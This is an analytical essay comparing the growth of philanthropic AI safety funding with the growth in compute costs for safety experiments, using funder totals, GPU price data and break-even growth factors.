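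One person replied by questioning why compute deserved special attention, since the sums in the example were small compared with a researcher's yearly salary. Another argued that if a project was worth a researcher's time, an extra $10,000 for compute was very unlikely to make it a bad investment. At the $300,000 a year used above, $10,000 pays for less than two weeks of work, so an experiment that saves a researcher two weeks is worth that much in time alone.

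This answer works for experiments that cost thousands of dollars but not for much larger ones. The pre-training for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, more than employing such a researcher for a year and a half. The team had a good reason to spend it, because fine-tuning an existing model couldn't have shown what happens when a model never sees the dangerous text. A funder could ask for a similar justification whenever an experiment costs more than the people running it, and approve cheaper experiments as part of a general budget.

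A third reply opposed donating more for compute, almost regardless of its price. It argued that AI companies already run many experiments and that experiments on today's models can't solve the central problem. It mentioned the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which a model's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. If that happened, tests on earlier models could be misleading.

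The first half of this objection has some support. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), though the estimate relies on rough labels from a single week. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If only a tenth of that was for research, safety's 6% share would be about $60 million in three months, or 23 times the three-year grant for Steinhardt's lab.

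Donors therefore can't expect to match the companies' experiments, but they can pay for work the companies have less reason to do, such as checking the companies' claims or studying safeguards for models that anyone can download. Resolution gives another reason for researchers to stay independent. If they find only obstacles to making advanced AI safe, they can say so more loudly from outside the companies.

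The second half of the objection depends on how advanced AI will develop, which is disputed. If abilities and behaviour change gradually, experiments on each generation of models give useful evidence about the next, and it is worth paying to stay close to the frontier. If they change suddenly, funding theoretical research might do more good, and that research needs little compute unless AI does it.

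### A nonprofit that buys compute

*Just Compute* proposed a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and share them among academics and charities. Its cluster would serve safety research along with AI ethics and scientific uses of AI. Researchers would apply through a simple process, and donors could reserve their money for particular subjects. The purchases were also meant to slow AI companies down by leaving them fewer chips.

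That last benefit would be very small, because a $1 billion purchase would be only about 0.1% of a year's spending on AI chips and data centres. It would make a huge difference to safety researchers, as $1 billion is nearly 400 times the 2025 grant to Steinhardt's lab.

A reader asked why researchers should prefer time on one nonprofit's chips to cash, which they could spend with any cloud provider or on something other than compute. One answer was that GPU time might be underpriced. If AI systems soon learn to do valuable research, demand for chips will rise sharply, and a nonprofit that already owns some will be protected from higher prices. The 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 shows that prices can jump, at least for a few months. But a funder could get similar protection from a long rental contract, or from shares in chip makers, without running any machines.

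The proposer conceded that operating a data centre probably didn't make sense, but thought an organisation devoted to compute would be efficient to run and easy to explain to donors.

Owning chips is less attractive than the purchase price suggests. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But the purchase price excludes electricity and staff, and the chips quickly become outdated. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a dollar will buy about seven times as much compute after five years. A team that rents for a few months at a time can benefit from this improvement by switching to newer chips, provided that rental prices for the same amount of compute also fall.

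Readers of the earlier proposal for a shared alignment cluster made the same case for renting. One pointed to a Google programme that lent researchers its own AI chips for free but didn't cover the related cloud charges. Many people couldn't pay those charges, which were under $500 a month, so they left chip time worth more than $50,000 a month unused. The reader suggested that donors pay the charges. The proposal's author largely agreed and thought a shared cluster would be much less urgent if this worked.

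## The growth rates side by side

Funding and costs come together in one formula:

growth factor of affordable experiments = funding growth × growth in compute's share of spending / growth in cost per experiment

A result above 1 means donors' money pays for more experiments each year. If compute's share of spending stays the same, the middle term is 1 and only funding and cost affect the result.

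The cost factors based on Epoch AI's long-term trends are 0.67 for fixed-task training, 1.50 for processing the same number of tokens with the newest model, and 3.36 for a proportional experiment. Using the price-performance figure without the inflation adjustment (1.45) would raise all three by about 3%, too little to change whether funding or costs grow faster.

### Funding growth in each period

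For 2019 to 2024, the philanthropic totals rebuilt from grant records give

(88.3 / 40)^(1/5) = 1.17

For 2024 to 2026, Coefficient Giving's own totals give (1,000 / 168)^(1/2) = 2.44.

Spreading the same commitments over the length of the grants requires a figure for 2023, which Coefficient Giving hasn't published. In the public records, its 2023 grants were 72% of its 2024 grants. Applying that share to the $168 million gives about $122 million. If grants up to 2025 last two years and those from 2026 last three, yearly spending is

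2024: (122 + 168) / 2 = $145 million

2026: 351 / 2 + 1,000 / 3 = $509 million

This is a growth factor of 1.87 a year. With two-year grants throughout, it would be 2.16.

The three cases after 2026 compare 2026 with 2028, the first full year after Anthropic's lock-ups end. All assume that Coefficient Giving keeps committing $1 billion a year. They add money from the Anthropic employees' pledges and the company match, worth about $66 billion at the $83 offer price.

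| Case | Yearly payout | Share for technical safety | New money in 2028 | Growth factor, 2026 to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5% | 1% | $10 million | 1.00 |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | $332 million | 1.15 |
| High | 20% | 20% | $2.7 billion | 1.91 |

The share price has little effect on the middle case. At $111.50, Anthropic's opening price, the growth factor would be 1.20, and at half the offer price it would be 1.08. The payout and the share for technical safety matter far more. In Asterisk, Berger said that how quickly the money appears is especially uncertain in the early years, which these cases cover.

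### The comparison

Each cell names the side that grows faster and divides the larger growth factor by the smaller one.

| Funding | Growth factor | Fixed-task (0.67) | Current-model (1.50) | Proportional (3.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 1.17 | Funding, by 1.7 | Costs, by 1.3 | Costs, by 2.9 |
| 2024 to 2026, commitments | 2.44 | Funding, by 3.6 | Funding, by 1.6 | Costs, by 1.4 |
| 2024 to 2026, spread over grant terms | 1.87 | Funding, by 2.8 | Funding, by 1.2 | Costs, by 1.8 |
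| After 2026, low case | 1.00 | Funding, by 1.5 | Costs, by 1.5 | Costs, by 3.4 |
| After 2026, middle case | 1.15 | Funding, by 1.7 | Costs, by 1.3 | Costs, by 2.9 |
| After 2026, high case | 1.91 | Funding, by 2.8 | Funding, by 1.3 | Costs, by 1.8 |

In every row, funding grows faster than fixed-task costs and slower than proportional costs. Current-model costs grew faster than funding until 2024 and have grown more slowly since.

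The last three rows count commitments, and spending will lag behind them. If Coefficient Giving's commitments stay at $1 billion, its grantees' spending still rises from $509 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2028, by a factor of 1.40 a year. Adding the middle case's $332 million, assuming it is spent as it arrives, raises the factor to 1.62, slightly above the growth factor for current-model costs. Researchers' spending could therefore keep growing faster than those costs for two years after commitments have almost stopped growing. After 2028, the lag no longer adds to spending growth.

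### Break-even growth

If the compute share stays constant, funding breaks even when it grows as fast as the cost of an experiment, so the break-even factors are the cost factors in the table's header. A funder whose grantees run fixed-task experiments could cut its budget by a third every year and still pay for the same number of experiments. The budget has to grow by half each year for current-model experiments and more than triple each year for proportional ones.

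To keep up with current-model costs, funding would have needed to grow from $40 million in 2019 to about $300 million in 2024. To keep up with proportional costs, it would have needed to reach $17 billion. On the same measure, funding would need to reach $11.3 billion in 2028, compared with $1 billion in 2026. The Anthropic employees' pool could cover the difference only if it paid out about 16% a year, all of it to technical safety.

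These factors depend on what researchers pay for compute and on how long frontier training keeps growing at its current pace.

| Measure | Long-term trend | Renting chips from 2020–2023 at posted prices | Trend, but training runs stop getting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Current-model | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Proportional | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The rental column uses posted prices from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026). The median hourly price for chips released between 2020 and 2023, such as the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, so the same work on these chips cost about 8% more each year.

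The last column assumes that training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, training compute would grow 5 / 1.4 = 3.6-fold a year. Even then, funding would have to grow much faster than in the high case to keep up with costs that rise in proportion to compute.

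Developers might instead make up for it by using more chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's building plans and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. Epoch AI expects the supply of chips to matter more once the leading companies hold a large share of the world's compute.

### One funder's experiments in 2019, 2024 and 2026

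Suppose a funder gives $10 million in 2024, and its grantees spend 20% of it ($2 million) on compute. If one experiment costs $50,000 that year under all three measures, the compute money pays for 40 experiments. The costs for 2019 and 2026 follow from the growth factors. For example, a fixed-task experiment costs $50,000 × 1.49⁵ = $367,000 in 2019.

The table gives two versions of the budget. One stays at $10 million every year, and the other moves with the field, from $4.5 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2026, using the factor of 1.87 for the last two years.

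| Measure | Cost per experiment in 2019, 2024 and 2026 | Experiments with a constant budget | Experiments with a budget that follows the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task | $367,000; $50,000; $22,500 | 5.4; 40; 89 | 2.5; 40; 310 |
| Current-model | $6,600; $50,000; $113,000 | 300; 40; 18 | 140; 40; 62 |
| Proportional | $118; $50,000; $563,000 | 17,000; 40; 3.6 | 7,700; 40; 12 |

With the growing budget, the funder can afford over a hundred times as many fixed-task experiments in 2026 as in 2019. On the current-model measure, it has recovered some of the loss but can still afford fewer than half as many experiments as in 2019. The proportional count has fallen by more than 99%.

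The proportional figures for 2019 show how cheap it was to work at a given fraction of frontier scale, not how much research took place. An experiment that cost $118 that year used a tiny part of what was then a small training run, and nobody was likely to run 7,700 of them.

### Changing the start year, the funders and the compute share

The choice of start year matters mainly for the current-model measure. From the 2017 estimate of $9 million, funding grew by a factor of 1.39 a year to 2024, still less than the 1.50 for costs. The only estimate for 2020 is Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million. Funding grew faster than costs if it started at the lower end (a factor of 1.72 a year) and slower if it started at the upper end (1.15).

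Over the two periods combined, from 2019 to 2026, funding grew by a factor of 1.44 a year in commitments, or 1.34 if the recent commitments are spread over their grant terms. Both are below 1.50. This assumes that the whole field grew as fast as Coefficient Giving after 2024, which is roughly true for 2026. Coefficient Giving, SFF and the six smaller funders together total about $502 million in 2025 and $1.36 billion in 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.8 for Coefficient Giving alone. Doubling Longview's half-year figure raises the combined factor to 3.1.

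The choice of funder matters more to a group with only one. SFF's AI grants fell in 2024 to 0.44 times their previous level. That is below even the fixed-task break-even, so a group that relied on SFF could probably afford less of everything that year. SFF's forecast for 2026 implies that its grants will change by a factor of 0.9 to 1.3 per year from the 2024 total, which is too little to keep up with the cost of current-model experiments.

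Including academic money could also change the earlier growth rate. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts universities' contribution at about $1 million a year, excluding National Science Foundation grants, but the upper bound is $64 million. If universities had contributed $64 million every year, total funding would have grown by a factor of only 1.08 a year from 2019 to 2024.

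Technical research's share of AI safety funding in 2019 is missing, so the growth in technical funding alone is uncertain. The share was probably about 44% in 2024, judging by Open Philanthropy's grants. If it had doubled since 2019, technical funding would have grown by a factor of 1.34 a year instead of 1.17. Technical funding would have kept pace with current-model costs only if its share had been below 13% in 2019. That seems low, though the Georgetown grant alone could have reduced the share substantially. This problem affects the later figures less, since Coefficient Giving describes its totals as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

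A group can make up for slow funding growth by spending a larger share of its budget on compute, but only for a while. If that share rises from 20% to 40% over two years, the group's compute budget grows by an extra factor of 1.41 a year. Combined with funding growth of 1.87, that makes 2.64, which is well above the current-model break-even but below the proportional one. To keep up with proportional costs, the share would have to rise from 20% to 36%, then 65%, then 116%, which is impossible.

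The share could still rise fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was recently doubling about every month. A fellow who spent $500 a month on agents and increased that spending at the same rate would reach MATS's $16,000 limit in five months. OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices, so an outside group would probably have to stop increasing its use much sooner. Any money it moves from salaries to compute also leaves fewer people to run the experiments, unless agents do that work.

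### Where the evidence clashes

Replacing McAleese's 2024 figure for Open Philanthropy with the foundation's own $168 million raises the field's growth since 2019 to a factor of 1.37 a year, still below the current-model break-even. The 2019 estimate may have missed money in the same way, in which case 1.17 is closer to the true rate. Mixing the two series would distort the result far more. From McAleese's $63.6 million in 2024 to the foundation's $1 billion in 2026, funding would appear to grow by a factor of 4.0 a year, faster than even proportional costs.

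*The price of a GPU-hour.* Chips that companies bought in 2025 offered on average 91% more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2024, according to Epoch AI. But SemiAnalysis, which surveys buyers and sellers of compute, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

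The current-model result for 2024 to 2026 depends on how this conflict is resolved. At the posted rental prices for older chips, the break-even is 2.4. Coefficient Giving's commitments only just match it, and spending falls behind by a factor of 1.3. In the low case, even fixed-task training would become slightly less affordable after 2026.

Renters can't always move to a newer chip. In November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked were sold out of H100s and H200s.

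The factor of 1.50 assumes that answers stay the same length, so that a test uses the same number of tokens each year. Without that assumption, the factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 18. Gundlach and colleagues measured 3 to 18, while the factor between the two large testing projects of 2022 and 2025 was 1.1 to 1.3. Current-model costs outgrow even the recent commitments if the factor is 3, but funding kept pace even before 2024 if it is 1.1.

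Evaluators are probably closer to the higher figure, unless they cut back their tests to fit a budget. They received most of the technical funding that Open Philanthropy had recorded by October 2024.

The proportional column uses a growth factor of 3.36 for the cost of the largest training runs, but Cottier and Rahman's doubling time implies 2.8, and Poleg's chart suggests only 2.0 since GPT-4. At 2.0, Coefficient Giving's commitments outgrew proportional costs, though spending still didn't. The disagreement is about the newest closed models, for which nobody outside the companies has a good cost estimate.

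The result for 2026 alone is close. Proportional costs at a factor of 3.36 would require $1.18 billion in commitments, and Coefficient Giving has said only that it expects to exceed $1 billion.

Estimates of the yearly fall in the price of answers at a fixed capability differ far more, but the disagreement doesn't affect the comparison. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Even if prices fell only 5-fold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, a funder could cut its budget by 80% a year and ask the same questions.

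### Growth and size are different things

Funding can grow faster than costs and still be tiny compared with what AI companies spend. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 grew almost as fast as OpenAI's planned compute spending, so they stayed at roughly 2% of it. Most of that money pays for people and expenses other than compute.

If Coefficient Giving's grantees spent 20% of their $509 million on compute, that would be $102 million for the year. Anthropic spends about that much on compute and infrastructure in a day, based on the yearly rate of close to $40 billion given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

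Even if safety funding grows faster than compute spending, such a gap closes slowly. If safety funding started at 2% of a company's compute spending and quadrupled every year while the company's spending tripled, the funding would take almost 14 years to catch up. In the first year, the gap in dollars would roughly triple.

A budget that is small compared with a company's may still be enough for the research. An experiment that used one ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest training run cost about $112,000 in mid-2025, and would cost about $376,000 a year later if the trend held. At the later price, the same $102 million would pay for about 270 such experiments, which is still a lot of research, though the number is falling. If each experiment used one hundredth of the largest run's compute, the money would pay for fewer than three.

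Discounts and donated compute increase what a budget can buy but don't slow the growth in costs. Cloud providers charge about 46% less for chips from 2020 to 2023 if they can interrupt the job, according to Sarı. A team whose work can survive interruptions gets nearly twice as much compute for its money, minus the cost of restarting. Growth in current-model costs would cancel that gain in about a year and a half, and growth in proportional costs would cancel it in about six months.

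A fall in the value of AI companies would affect both funding and the cost of experiments. If a crash halved Coefficient Giving's commitments by 2028, each year's commitments would be 0.71 times the previous year's, still just above the fixed-task break-even. The crash would probably also reduce demand for GPUs and slow the growth of frontier training, so current-model and proportional experiments might not become as unaffordable as the fall in funding alone would suggest.
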